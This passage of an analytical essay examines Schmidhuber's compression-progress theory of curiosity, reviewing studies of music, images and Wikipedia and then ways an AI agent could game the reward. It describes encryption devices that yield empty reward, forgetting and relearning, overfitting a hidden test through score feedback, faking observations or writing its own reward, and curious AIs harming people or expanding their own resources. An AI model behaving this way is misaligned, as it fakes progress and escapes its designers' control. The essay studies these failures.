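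The brain scans also do not show whether listeners enjoyed learning. Cheung and colleagues found that activity in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the brain's reward system, reflected uncertainty but not surprise. In the 2023 scans, activity in the ventral striatum, the larger region that contains the nucleus accumbens, depended on uncertainty and surprise in combination. But Hansen, Dietz and Vuust (2017) point out in *Predictions and the brain* that a listener can be wrong about which chord comes next or about how much they will like it. A reward region may respond to an error about liking, which does not require the listener to get better at predicting music.

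### Hearing the same melody again

Repeating melodies is a closer test of compression progress, because listeners can learn a melody over several hearings. In their second study, Gold and colleagues played 12 melodies seven times each to 27 people, who rated them as they listened. Liking fell with repetition, as Schmidhuber would expect. His theory also predicts that simple melodies grow stale first, while complicated ones become more rewarding as listeners begin to find their patterns. This would move the peak of the inverted U towards more complicated melodies, but the researchers found no significant change in the curve (p = 0.38).

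This is weak evidence against the theory, because a study with 12 melodies could easily miss a small shift. Listeners also heard over 40 minutes of music in the session, so they may have become tired or bored. The researchers did not measure how well the listeners learned the melodies.

*Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward* (Kathios, Sachs and colleagues, 2024) gave listeners more to learn by using melodies composed in the Bohlen-Pierce scale. This scale divides a tripling of frequency into 13 steps, whereas most musical systems are built around a doubling. Across nine studies, 1,185 adults in the United States and China heard such melodies up to 16 times, then rated them along with versions whose endings broke the harmonic rules.

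In the first four studies, with 667 people, familiarity rose quickly over the first few hearings and then levelled off. Liking rose slightly with the number of hearings, and people preferred the endings that followed the rules. Both effects were real but tiny, together explaining about 0.4% of the variation in liking.

If familiarity is a fair guide to learning, people learned fastest during the first few hearings. The reward for compression progress should therefore have been largest then and almost gone by the sixteenth hearing, but average liking was slightly higher after many hearings than after few. Only the third of participants who were least responsive to music showed a significant rise and fall in liking. In Schmidhuber's terms, the ratings followed beauty more than interestingness. But people gave these ratings after the learning phase, so they may have judged how beautiful a melody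 was rather than how much they had enjoyed getting to know it.

Matthew Sachs, one of the researchers, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *What Comes Next?* that he would still expect liking to fall once a melody became too repetitive. Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, also found that repetition increased liking. Gold and colleagues suggest that repetition has this effect when the hearings are spread out, because listeners forget some details and can keep learning. Under Schmidhuber's formula, however, relearning earns no net reward.

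### The urge to move

*The Pleasurable Urge to Move to Music* (Matthews, Stupacher and Vuust, 2023) explains the urge to dance by learning progress, which it defines as the rate at which prediction errors fall. People feel this urge most with moderately syncopated rhythms, in which some notes fall on weak beats and leave strong beats silent. A very regular rhythm produces no errors to reduce, and a very irregular one makes the beat too hard to find. With moderate syncopation, listeners can reduce their errors by adjusting their sense of the beat, or by tapping or dancing, which adds sensations that match the beat they expect.

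This account is close to Schmidhuber's, but it is a proposal, not a new experiment. The inverted U it sets out to explain comes from comparing rhythms of different complexity, not from tracking how a listener's errors fall over time. Dance music is also hard for the account to explain. Matthews and colleagues describe learning as a continual refinement of the listener's sense of the beat, but people keep dancing to a drum loop that can repeat every few seconds for several minutes, even though an unchanging loop soon leaves little to refine.

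### Images

Studies of images have also mostly related liking to complexity at a single viewing. *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* (beim Graben, 2025) reports that Güçlütürk and colleagues found an inverted U for computer-generated images. It also cites an analysis of almost 140,000 paintings as support for the curve, but that analysis compared two statistical properties of the paintings, entropy and complexity, and did not measure how much anyone liked them.

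Grzywacz and Aleem (2022) review research on sight and hearing in *Does Amount of Information Support Aesthetic Values?* and conclude that people tend to resist too much entropy, but that the amount of information they prefer varies greatly. The amount of information also competes with other qualities, such as symmetry. Because preferences differ so much, an average can be misleading. Suppose one viewer rates a simple, a moderate and a complicated image 9, 6 and 1, and another rates them 1, 6 and 9. The average ratings of 5, 6 and 5 form an inverted U, although neither viewer likes the moderate image best.

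These results do not show how liking changes as a viewer learns a pattern. An experiment described earlier, in which students gradually shifted their attention to more complex streams of shapes, comes closer to showing this, but it measured attention, not pleasure.

### Paths through Wikipedia

In *Curiosity as filling, compressing, and reconfiguring knowledge networks*, Patankar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built a growing network from the browsing history of each of 149 people who had explored Wikipedia freely. They added pages in the order the person first visited them and joined any two pages connected by a hyperlink. They also built networks for 30 disciplines, such as calculus and linguistics, adding concepts by the year they originated.

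Their measure of compressibility is based on a walk through the network that follows links at random. If the pages are sorted into groups, recording only the group visited at each step takes fewer bits than recording the page. To calculate compressibility, they find the largest possible saving for each possible number of groups and average the results.

Suppose eight pages form two groups of four, and each page links to the other three in its group and to one page in the other group. A wanderer who follows links at random always has four to choose from, so recording each page visited takes 2 bits a step. The group changes only one time in four, so recording only the group takes 0.811 bits a step, a saving of 1.189 bits. If each page instead had two links inside its group and two outside, the group would change half the time and the saving would be only 1 bit. Networks with tighter clusters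 are therefore more compressible.

Patankar and colleagues compared each network with 25 copies in which they rewired the links at random while keeping the number of links to each page. The individual readers' networks were clearly more compressible than these copies at every stage of growth. The disciplines' networks were only slightly more compressible, and the difference almost disappeared in the later stages. They suggest that individuals need compact knowledge because their memory is limited, whereas a group can divide the details among its members.

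A compressible network does not prove that the reader wanted to compress anything, because Wikipedia itself is organised into clusters. Pages about volcanoes link to each other, so even a reader who clicked links at random would probably collect a clustered network. Rewiring the links destroys these clusters, so a fairer control would be a simulated reader who starts from the same page, follows real links at random and visits the same number of pages.

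The measure also differs from Schmidhuber's, which counts only savings that still allow the whole history to be recovered. Here it can't be, because only the group is recorded and not the page the wanderer visited. The links are also Wikipedia's, and may not match the connections in a reader's memory.

The individual networks also had fewer gaps of some kinds than the rewired copies and were more flexible, meaning their concepts could move relative to one another in more ways. Patankar and colleagues take these results as support for two other theories of curiosity, so the data do not support compression alone. The researchers tracked compressibility as the networks grew, but did not test whether readers chose the pages that would increase it most or enjoyed those pages more.

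### Separating compressibility from progress

The evidence on music gives some support to the idea that people like what they can predict fairly well. It gives much less support to the idea that they enjoy getting better at predicting, mainly because researchers have seldom measured that improvement. Researchers could start testing the second idea with the liking ratings they already have. IDyOM, a program that predicts melodies, learns from each piece as it plays, so they could re-encode the opening of a melody using what the program has learned by the end and count the bits saved. If Schmidhuber is right, this saving should predict liking better than average surprisal does.

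A new experiment could measure each listener's progress. Short melodies would come from three sources, each marked by a colour and all using the same eight notes from an unfamiliar scale. One source follows an easy rule that listeners soon learn, another follows a hard rule that takes most of the session to learn, and the third is partly random. Every melody is new, so memorising a tune does not help. At intervals, the music stops and the listener says how likely each note is to come next. The probability the listener gave to the actual next note determines its code length.

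The table shows code lengths that would separate the theories.

| Bits per note | Easy rule | Hard rule | Partly random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 0.5, steady | 3, about to fall | 1.5, steady |
| Halfway through | 0.5, steady | 1.5, falling | 1.5, steady |
| At the end | 0.5, steady | 0.5, steady | 1.5, steady |

The computer would play all three sources equally often, and between rounds the listener would choose a source and rate their enjoyment. Halfway through, people who like compressible music should choose the easy rule, while people who seek progress should choose the hard one. People who like a moderate 1.5 bits of surprise should find the hard rule and the partly random source equally attractive. By the end, people who like compressible music should like the two rules equally, people who like moderate surprise should prefer the partly random source, and people who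 seek progress should have no preference.

The most informative result would be how enjoyment of the melodies that follow the hard rule changes over time. If it rose while listeners were learning the rule and fell once they had mastered it, even though the melodies were then at their most predictable, compression progress would be the better explanation. If it rose and stayed high, people would be enjoying compressibility itself. The same design would work for images, with patterns of coloured tiles in place of melodies.

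## How the reward can be earned without useful learning

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Schmidhuber presented compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, art, science and humour. He recommended it as a goal for AI, saying that an AI with this goal would do science and make art. During questions, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, said the AI could earn far more reward by building a device that chooses a secret key at random, uses it to encrypt a regular stream of 1s and 0s, and then reveals the key.

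Encryption makes data look random to anyone without the key. Suppose the device encrypts a billion zeros with a 128-bit key. Until the key appears, the agent's compressor has to store the stream at 1 bit per symbol. Afterwards it can instead store the key, the fact that the original was all zeros, and a decryption program of perhaps 10,000 bits. This saves almost a billion bits, compared with the 1,300 that the law of gravity saved on the falling apple described earlier. The device can then pick a new key and start again. An ordinary computer can encrypt a billion bits in less than a second.

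The agent has made its history more compressible without tampering with the measurement, and what it learned is true. But the key is useless outside the device, which the agent built only to have something to decrypt. Yudkowsky's broader point was that designers tend to picture the ordinary ways of pursuing a goal, such as doing physics, and do not look for the extreme ones.

The agent could earn this reward even without being given the answer. The device could use weak keys, in which all but 20 bits are zero, and never reveal them. The agent would then find each key itself by trying about a million possibilities. This is a discovery made by effort, as in Schmidhuber's account of science. The agent could repeat it forever, although few people would enjoy doing it more than once.

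### How much is a seed worth?

Steve Rayhawk made a similar objection, which Looks published in 2010. Rayhawk imagined an agent that observes 2ⁿ bits from a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. The agent then looks up the n-bit seed. With n = 20, the sequence has 1,048,576 bits, so learning the seed saves about a million bits, and adding one bit to the seed doubles the reward.

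Looks showed that the reward depends on how the designer penalizes running time and on which programs the agent can find. The table applies his analysis to n = 20, leaving out the length of the generator.

| Agent | Cost before learning the seed | Cost afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time is free | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Running time costs its logarithm | 44.3 | 40 | 4.3 |
| The agent cannot search for the seed | 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,556 |

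If running time isn't counted, a short program can try every seed until one reproduces the opening of the sequence. The program only has to store that opening, which is about as long as the seed, so learning the seed saves no space.

If the designer adds the logarithm of the running time as a penalty, the search program's penalty is slightly larger. Searching takes about n · 2ⁿ steps, while generating the sequence from a known seed takes about 2ⁿ, so the penalties differ by log₂ n, or 4.3 bits.

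An agent that cannot carry out the search gets the full reward. Looks points out that Schmidhuber built curiosity in because real agents have limited computing power, so the theory is meant for agents of this kind.

Rayhawk's example has a weakness, though. The search takes only about n times as many steps as generating the sequence, so an agent that can handle the sequence can nearly manage the search. A laptop could test a million seeds within seconds. Yudkowsky's version avoids this because even a short key can have far more possible values than the stream has bits. Trying every 128-bit key at a trillion keys a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. In theory, penalizing the logarithm of running time would still limit the reward for a million-bit stream to about 115 bits. But the agent would have to use a search program as its compressor, and Schmidhuber's procedure tests a compressor by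 running it, which would take too long here.

Studying the encrypted stream for longer would not help either. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) divides the shortest description that an observer with limited time can use into a model and the information that the model cannot predict. The model's length is the "epiplexity", which measures learnable structure. The paper proves that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity for such an observer, while the unpredictable part is almost as long as the output. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also requires the output's length to grow no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length, so it does not cover Rayhawk's 2ⁿ bits.

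The agent can therefore learn almost nothing from the stream until the key arrives, and then it learns 128 bits. A reward for information gain would be about 128 bits, however long the stream is. A reward for compression progress instead grows with every symbol the key explains, as it does for a scientific law.

### Weighting the data by importance

Looks's remedy is to weight the bits saved according to how important the data is. Pseudorandom sequences would have a weight of zero, while images of faces or the knowledge in books would have a positive weight. He considers this less elegant than the original principle but perhaps more practical.

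The weight on worthless data has to be zero or very close to it. OMNI, which uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, multiplies the weight of boring tasks by 0.001. With that factor, the billion-bit stream would still earn the agent a million bits of reward, far more than most useful discoveries.

Weights based on subject matter are also easy to get around. A photograph of a face with a million pixels can hide a million encrypted bits, one in the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness. If images of faces have full weight, revealing the key earns the agent a million bits of reward per photograph. The weights would therefore have to depend on the pattern the agent has found, and someone or something would have to judge whether that pattern is worth knowing. A language model could probably recognise the hidden key as worthless, but the agent would then be following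 the judge's idea of what is interesting. Schmidhuber's formula was supposed to make such a judge unnecessary.

### What a lifetime of reward adds up to

The formula itself shows why encrypted data earn so much. In Schmidhuber's notation, the reward at each step is

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)),

the cost of the history with the old compressor minus its cost with the new one. Let A(t+1) be the extra cost of the latest observation when it arrives, before the compressor has learned from it:

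A(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t), h(≤t)).

Substituting this into the reward gives

r(t+1) = A(t+1) + C(p(t), h(≤t)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)).

When these rewards are added up over the agent's life, the last term of each step cancels the middle term of the next. What remains is

total reward = A(2) + A(3) + … + A(T) − C(p(T), h(≤T)) + C(p(1), h(≤1)).

The total reward is the number of bits needed to encode the data when they arrive, minus the number needed to encode the whole history at the end, plus a constant for the starting point. The agent earns the most reward from data that look random when they arrive and later turn out to be simple.

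The next table applies this to streams of a million symbols. The agent already has the decryption program and can store a run of zeros in almost no bits.

| What arrives | Bits on arrival | Bits at the end | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A million tosses of a fair coin | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The key, then a million encrypted zeros | 128 | 128 | 0 |
| A million encrypted zeros, then the key | 1,000,128 | 128 | 1,000,000 |

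The last two rows contain the same data in a different order. The order would hardly matter to an observer with unlimited computing time. Finzi and colleagues prove that it matters to an observer with limited time, assuming that suitable functions exist that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An observer with limited time needs more bits to predict such a function's output and then its input than to predict the input and then the output.

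The calculation also supports Yudkowsky's claim that nothing earns more reward than the encryption device. If a compressor never uses more than 1 bit for a binary symbol, the agent cannot earn more than 1 bit per symbol, and the device comes within 128 bits of this limit. Learning physics earns much less, because once an agent knows the law of gravity, it needs few bits to encode each new falling apple and has little left to save. The device avoids this decline by changing the key.

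Finzi and colleagues use almost the same difference, the data's code length on arrival minus its final code length, to estimate how much information a neural network has absorbed during training. On a graph of the network's loss, this is the area between the curve and its final level. They warn that the estimate is not rigorous, and they intend it for ordinary training data, not for a stream followed by its key. For the last row of the table, the estimate would be about a million bits, although the agent learned only 128. A large total reward therefore does not show that an agent has learned a lot.

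### Forgetting and relearning

An agent can also know less, so that it needs more bits to encode data when they first arrive. Suppose it has a rule that predicts 1,000 binary symbols perfectly and takes negligibly few bits to store.

| Step | Cost of the history afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forgets the rule | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| It takes in 500 more symbols that follow the rule | 1,500 | 0 |
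| It relearns the rule | 0 | +1,500 |

The agent ends with a net reward of 500, but it knows exactly what it would have known if it had remembered the rule. In that case, the new symbols would have taken no extra bits to encode when they arrived and would have earned no reward. Relearning the rule only recovers the reward lost by forgetting it, so the net reward comes entirely from the data that arrived between forgetting and relearning.

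This result follows from the formula, not from an experiment. To exploit it, an agent needs some influence over its compressor. Schmidhuber's controller can observe the compressor's state, but a separate learning algorithm changes that state. However, the controller chooses what the agent observes, and neural networks tend to forget old skills when they train on new data. The controller could therefore make the compressor forget the rule indirectly, by seeking out data that overwrite it. A program with access to its own files could erase the rule directly.

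Testing the compressor on the whole history makes the agent lose reward when it forgets, but the agent still gains overall after relearning. That gain can disappear if the agent discounts later rewards. With a million old symbols instead of a thousand, the agent would lose 1,000,000 bits now to gain 1,000,500 later, which is a net loss if it values later rewards even 0.1% less than immediate ones. Forgetting is therefore most attractive to an agent that discounts later rewards very little or can relearn quickly.

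An agent can get the same benefit more simply by putting off learning. If it suspects a pattern is easy, it can collect more examples before working out the rule, so the discovery saves more bits, as with the alternating sequence described earlier.

### Scoring progress on a hidden test

The ways to exploit the reward described so far rely on data that arrive while the agent is learning. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, remove this source of reward by measuring progress on a fixed test that the agent cannot see, choose or change. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable when people or machines optimise it.

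Let E(θ) be the average loss on the test, meaning the average surprisal of the correct answers, for a model with weights θ. The reward for each update is the old loss minus the new one:

r(t) = E(θ(t−1)) − E(θ(t)).

If the loss goes from 3 to 2, back up to 2.5 and then down to 1, the rewards are 1, −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to the overall improvement of 2. The intermediate losses cancel because the test never changes. Forgetting something and relearning it therefore earns no net reward, however much data the agent takes in between. The encryption device also earns nothing, unless its streams are part of the test.

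Noise in the test can provide only a limited reward. If the test consists of tosses of the biased coin described earlier, an agent that starts by assuming a fair coin can earn at most 0.531 bits per toss.

#### How far a finite test can mislead

A real test has a limited number of examples, n, so its average loss may differ from the true average over all the cases it represents. Let Δ be the largest such difference for any model the agent could reach. Mittal and Gupta prove that

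total reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ.

Only the first and last models affect the total, and the test can misjudge each by at most Δ. The bound therefore stays the same however many updates the agent makes. If there are N possible models and the loss lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≤ R √[ln(2N/δ) / (2n)].

In the experiments, R is about 4.6. With 1,000 possible models, 512 test examples and δ = 0.05, the false reward 2Δ is at most 0.94. A hundred times as many examples would lower that bound to 0.094. Across 20 runs, the measured Δ shrank in proportion to n^−0.527, close to the predicted n^−0.5.

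This formula is useless for a large neural network. A million weights of 16 bits each allow 2^16,000,000 models, so with 512 examples the bound on 2Δ exceeds 900, although the loss cannot exceed 4.6. Other ways of measuring a network's effective capacity may give better bounds, but Mittal and Gupta do not calculate one for the networks they train. They also wrote a computer-checked proof, in Lean, of the result about sums and of the 2Δ bound for any given Δ, but it does not establish how large Δ is for a particular network.

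#### What happens when the conditions fail

Mittal and Gupta broke each condition deliberately. The table compares the apparent improvement with the real one, both measured as a fall in loss.

| Change to the method | Apparent improvement | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Counting gains but not losses | 1.417 | −0.072 |
| Scoring the agent on data it chose | 29.0 to 30.0 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Training directly on a test of 24 examples | 2.39 | −1.50 |

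The first row shows the effect of clipping, which ignores every increase in loss. An agent whose loss alternates between 1 and 2 earns 1 unit each time the loss falls, so a hundred cycles earn 100 units with no overall improvement. The agent can do this without new data. This is a strong reason to keep negative rewards, which LPM and some of the other practical methods described earlier allow.

In the second row, the progress measured on the agent's own data was about forty times its actual progress. When Mittal and Gupta biased the data as strongly as they could, performance on the hidden test got slightly worse. Schmidhuber's rule is less vulnerable to this bias because it tests the compressor on the whole history, not only on the latest data, but the agent also chose most of that history.

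The third row is ordinary memorisation. An agent can also overfit a test without seeing any of its questions, if it receives its score often enough. Mittal and Gupta let an attacker submit 8,000 models to a test of 200 examples and see only the scores. The apparent improvement exceeded the real one by 3.24, about twice the supposed limit of 1.64, in all 20 runs. Repeated feedback led the attacker to models for which the assumed Δ was too small, so the result does not contradict the theorem.

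Several defences worked. Scoring each submission on a fresh sample of the test examples reduced the gap to 1.37, below the limit. Rounding the scores, revealing a score only when it clearly beat the previous best, and revealing just one score each eliminated the gap. A larger test also helped, since the attack always succeeded with up to 800 examples and always failed with 3,200 or more. But a curious agent needs frequent feedback to decide what to study next. A single score at the end is safe but gives it no guidance, and rounding hides the small improvements that make up most learning.

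Even a real improvement in loss may not produce more correct answers. When Mittal and Gupta changed only how confident a model was, its loss changed but its accuracy stayed exactly the same. Better-calibrated confidence is useful and shortens the code, but a designer who wants more correct answers would have to measure accuracy separately.

### Does the safer reward help an agent learn?

Mittal and Gupta also tested whether the reward helps a learner choose what to practise. They trained a model for 5,000 steps on 32 families of grid puzzles, eight of which were pure noise. A separate scheduler chose the next family, favouring those that had earned more reward. They compared different rewards using the same scheduler, and also tried fixed ways of choosing, including one that avoided all the noise. The results are averages over 20 runs.

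| Reward or way of choosing | Accuracy | Share of practice on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable families only | 0.391 | 0% |
| Progress on the hidden test | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| Uniform random choice | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Each family in turn | 0.371 | 25.0% |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | 0.347 | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

Progress on the hidden test beat prediction error in every run, but its lead over random choice was only 0.011. The lead was small partly because even avoiding all the noise improved on random choice by only 0.015. The agent still spent more than a fifth of its practice on noise, hardly less than an agent choosing at random. The curiosity module spent less time on noise but did worse, so avoiding noise does not fully explain the result.

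The comparison also favours the hidden test, because its reward measured progress on the kinds of puzzle used for the final score, information the other signals lacked. The experiment shows that the reward is usable, but gives little evidence that it makes an agent a much better explorer.

Stronger evidence comes from *CompassPlay* (2026), a system that trains language models as a problem-setter and a solver. A single model plays both roles in the coding experiments, as in *Absolute Zero*, while the theorem-proving experiments use two separate models. The problem-setter's reward is an estimate of how much practice on a new problem would reduce the solver's loss on a reference set chosen by the designers. The system calculates this estimate by comparing the direction in which the new problem would change the solver's weights with the direction that would help on the reference set, which avoids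 a separate training run for every problem.

In the coding experiments, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the problem-setter never saw. Compared with the difficulty reward from *Absolute Zero*, the new reward raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on coding tests and 2.7 points on mathematics tests. The mathematics result varied considerably between the three runs.

In theorem proving, the reference was a theorem the solver had already proved, and this time the problem-setter could see it. By the 75th round, 96% of the problem-setter's eligible problems were near copies of that theorem. Under the plain difficulty reward, the share of copies had fallen below 1% by the 40th round. A copy scores well because practising it changes the solver in almost the same way as practising the original, though it teaches nothing new. *CompassPlay* suppressed the copying by reducing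 the reward for problems whose wording overlapped with the reference. With this correction, the solver proved as many theorems as it had under the difficulty reward, in 40% less computing time, although each method had only one run.

Useless problems do not always ruin training. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, their problem-setter drifted towards artificial statements, but the estimated long-run success rate fell only from 67.1% to 65.5%. That drop is not much larger than the 1.1% by which such estimates varied. The solver also kept practising on the original theorems, which limited the damage.

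### The price of a fixed test

With a fixed test, the agent's total reward cannot exceed the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss, which is at most 4.6 in Mittal and Gupta's experiments. Once the agent has learned what the test covers, it has no reason to explore further. Schmidhuber's formula doesn't limit total reward, because new data keep adding to the amount that compression can save. This lets an agent stay curious indefinitely, but it also lets the agent earn reward from encrypted streams.

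The other drawback is that someone else decides what is worth learning, although the agent still computes its reward from its own learning. If the test covers European birds and the agent discovers a law of fluid flow, it earns nothing unless the law helps it on the test. It also earns nothing for finding a pattern in its own past that the test does not cover, which is the kind of discovery Herrmann and Schmidhuber consider most interesting. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that their guarantee does not show that a test includes everything its designer cares about.

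This trade-off is reasonable if the designer knows what the agent should learn and mainly wants to prevent false progress. It removes much of the reason for using curiosity if the agent is meant to explore subjects nobody understands. A designer could replace the test whenever the reward runs out, but people would have to keep finding new things worth testing. If the agent wrote the tests itself, it could again choose material that looks random at first and becomes simple once the key is revealed.

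## How a capable agent with this drive would behave

Schmidhuber expects curious AIs to do science and make art, and also to take an interest in living things, at least for a time. Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed the language model Grok, goes further and argues that a sufficiently curious AI would keep humanity going because people are interesting.

### What Schmidhuber and Musk expect

In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, Schmidhuber wrote that some AIs would remain fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". He expected most AIs to care more about space, which offers robots far more resources than Earth. Their self-replicating factories would transform the solar system and later the galaxy, with humans playing no significant role.

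He gave his reasons in a 2018 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*. He said AIs will lose interest in life once they understand it, as anyone does with things they understand, and will then find other AIs the most interesting source of information. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said he didn't think people should be afraid of AIs much smarter than themselves. In a 2024 statement in organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he said the near future will centre on humans, but in the long run AIs will spread where humans cannot follow. An undated podcast description on VoiceRank adds that he expects AI scientists to be motivated to protect life, though these are not his own words.

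Musk said in July 2023 that he planned to make xAI's models "maximally curious". According to Fortune (2023), he expected such an AI to be "pro-humanity" because humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity". He added that people are probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined (Fortune, 2023).

Musk defended the idea at length in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that eliminating humanity would free up resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, and that the AI would never find out how people might have developed. He called this a matter of probability, not certainty. He repeated the claim to the biographer Walter Isaacson in October. In the Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he also says a superintelligence would probably treat people as people treat chimpanzees in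 a nature reserve, mostly leaving them alone. In a December interview with Tablet magazine, also translated by 虎嗅网, he suggested a different goal for AI, maximising humanity's total freedom of action.

### Does interest lead to protection?

Schmidhuber's formula gives no reward for data that the agent already compresses as well as it ever will. Suppose studying a city saves an AI a million bits in the first year and the saving halves every year after that, while another use of the same land and equipment would save 100,000 bits every year. In the fifth year the city saves only 62,500 bits, so the AI gets more reward by replacing it. Schmidhuber accepts that the AIs' interest will end, and his optimism depends on them then going elsewhere.

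Musk can reply that people, unlike a law of physics, keep producing new things to learn. For that reply to work, the AI would also need to learn more from people than from anything else it could make with the same resources. Patel asked why it wouldn't find robots more interesting. Musk answered that extra copies of the same robot add very little. That is true, but Patel had a million different varieties of robot in mind.

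Even if people remained the best subject for the AI to study, its curiosity would not protect all of them. It might learn almost as much from a few thousand people, or from detailed recordings, as from all eight billion. People have protected chimpanzees, but have also used them in medical experiments.

An agent can learn things by experimenting that it cannot learn by watching. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 50% chance that children would invent a language if nobody ever spoke to them. Watching ordinary families provides no information about this, because adults speak in all of them. Raising a group of children in silence could provide one bit. An AI that values only information has a reason to run the experiment and gives no weight to the harm to the children.

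*Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people are one way to satisfy a drive for simple explanations but far from the most efficient, since devices like the one Yudkowsky described in 2009 would do it much faster. To show that a process can meet a target in ways its designer would never have chosen, it describes experiments from the 1970s in which Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles for slow population growth. Some beetles laid fewer eggs, some took longer to mature, and some ate larvae, but they did not evolve to eat less. The experiments only illustrate the point, since natural selection is not an AI.

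A better argument for the hopeful view is that an AI with access to the sun's light beyond Earth would give up very little by leaving people alone. Schmidhuber notes that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of that light. Even a slight interest in people might then be enough for the AI to spare them, but that interest would have to last, and the AI would have to reach space without first using up what people need on Earth.

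Curiosity alone would protect people only if they remained a source of new, learnable patterns that no source requiring fewer resources could match, and if the AI learned more from free and healthy people than from captive ones. A designer could avoid relying on these assumptions by making people's welfare or freedom a goal in itself, as Musk's December suggestion does, but the protection would then come from that goal and not from curiosity. The goal would need careful wording, since an AI could raise humanity's total freedom while taking away some people's.

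### Agents that seek only knowledge

Theorists have studied agents whose only goal is to learn. In 2011 Laurent Orseau defined a knowledge-seeking agent for deterministic worlds, where each hypothesis predicts exactly one observation after each action. A hypothesis that gets one wrong drops out for good. The probability ξ(h) that the agent's mixture of hypotheses gives to its history h is therefore the total initial weight of the hypotheses that remain. One version of the agent maximises

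−log₂ ξ(h),

so it looks for experiments that rule out as much as possible. If it starts with eight equally likely hypotheses and an experiment leaves two, ξ(h) is 1/4 and the agent has earned 2 bits.

This measure adds up the surprisal of every observation, so it leads to the noisy-TV problem in a world with chance events. The 2013 extension by Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter therefore rewards information gain instead.

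An agent of this kind also runs out of things to learn if its initial beliefs have finite entropy, meaning a finite average code length for the true hypothesis. It can expect to gain at most this much information in total, which is 10 bits if it starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter proved that the information the agent can still expect to gain falls towards zero. This happens either because it has learned everything its actions can reveal or because it has ended up somewhere with nothing more to learn, for instance after breaking its only camera. It then has no reason to preserve anything it has studied.

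#### Would a curious agent deceive itself?

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Orseau imagined giving four kinds of ideal agent a "delusion box", a device that the agent can program to replace its observations with any data it chooses.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it choose delusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward it receives | Yes, by showing itself the highest reward |
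| Goal seeker | Observations that show it has reached a goal | Yes, by faking those observations |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions | Yes, by making its observations trivial to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | Hypotheses ruled out | No, because the fake observations teach it nothing |

The knowledge seeker wrote the box's program, so it already knows what the program will show. Using the box would also cut it off from the world, the only source of further information.

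Schmidhuber's agent, which is not one of the four, is less safe than the knowledge seeker in two ways. First, its compressor has limited computing power, so a box that displayed encrypted data and then the key would give the agent a large reward. Second, its controller is a reinforcement learner, so if it found a way to write the reward number directly, the agent would behave as the first row of the table describes.

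#### Why unlimited exploration ends badly

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, over time, its expected future reward approaches the best that any policy could achieve from its current position. In 2020 Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter proved that an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. The result assumes that the real environment is not a "heaven", where the best achievable reward approaches the maximum.

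To see why, imagine a red button that the agent has never pressed. In one possible world the button destroys the agent, and in another it gives the maximum reward forever. The two worlds look identical until the agent presses it. An agent that never presses the button is not optimal in the second world. To keep its guarantee, the agent must therefore press it eventually, and it does so in the first world too. By the same reasoning, the agent eventually causes every event it could cause, including its own destruction, unless it first loses the power to do so, which is what incapacitation means here.

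The theorem covers Inq, the agent that explores in proportion to expected information gain, because Inq has this kind of guarantee. It does not cover every curious agent. An agent that simply maximises what it expects to learn has a reason to stay alive. If pressing the button would teach it 5 bits but carries a 1% risk of killing it before it can learn another 1,000, the expected loss of 10 bits outweighs the gain. But the agent has to know the risk beforehand, since it cannot learn from its own death, and this calculation leaves out any harm to others.

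Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed an agent called Mentee that gives up the universal guarantee and aims only to do as well as a mentor, who may be a person. The mentor chooses Mentee's exploratory actions, and Mentee asks the mentor to do so more often when it expects to learn more. This makes exploration about as safe as the mentor's judgement, but it rules out experiments that the mentor would never try, including some that an open-ended learner would need.

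### More sensors, memory and computing power

A robot that cannot see ultraviolet light will not learn about the ultraviolet patterns on flowers. The *Artificial Agency Program*, a draft research agenda, therefore argues that a curious agent should remove whichever limit on its senses, actions, memory or computing power most restricts its future learning, if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Musk welcomes a similar pressure. He told Patel that an AI can understand the universe only if it exists, and that this is a reason to spread intelligence and make it last longer.

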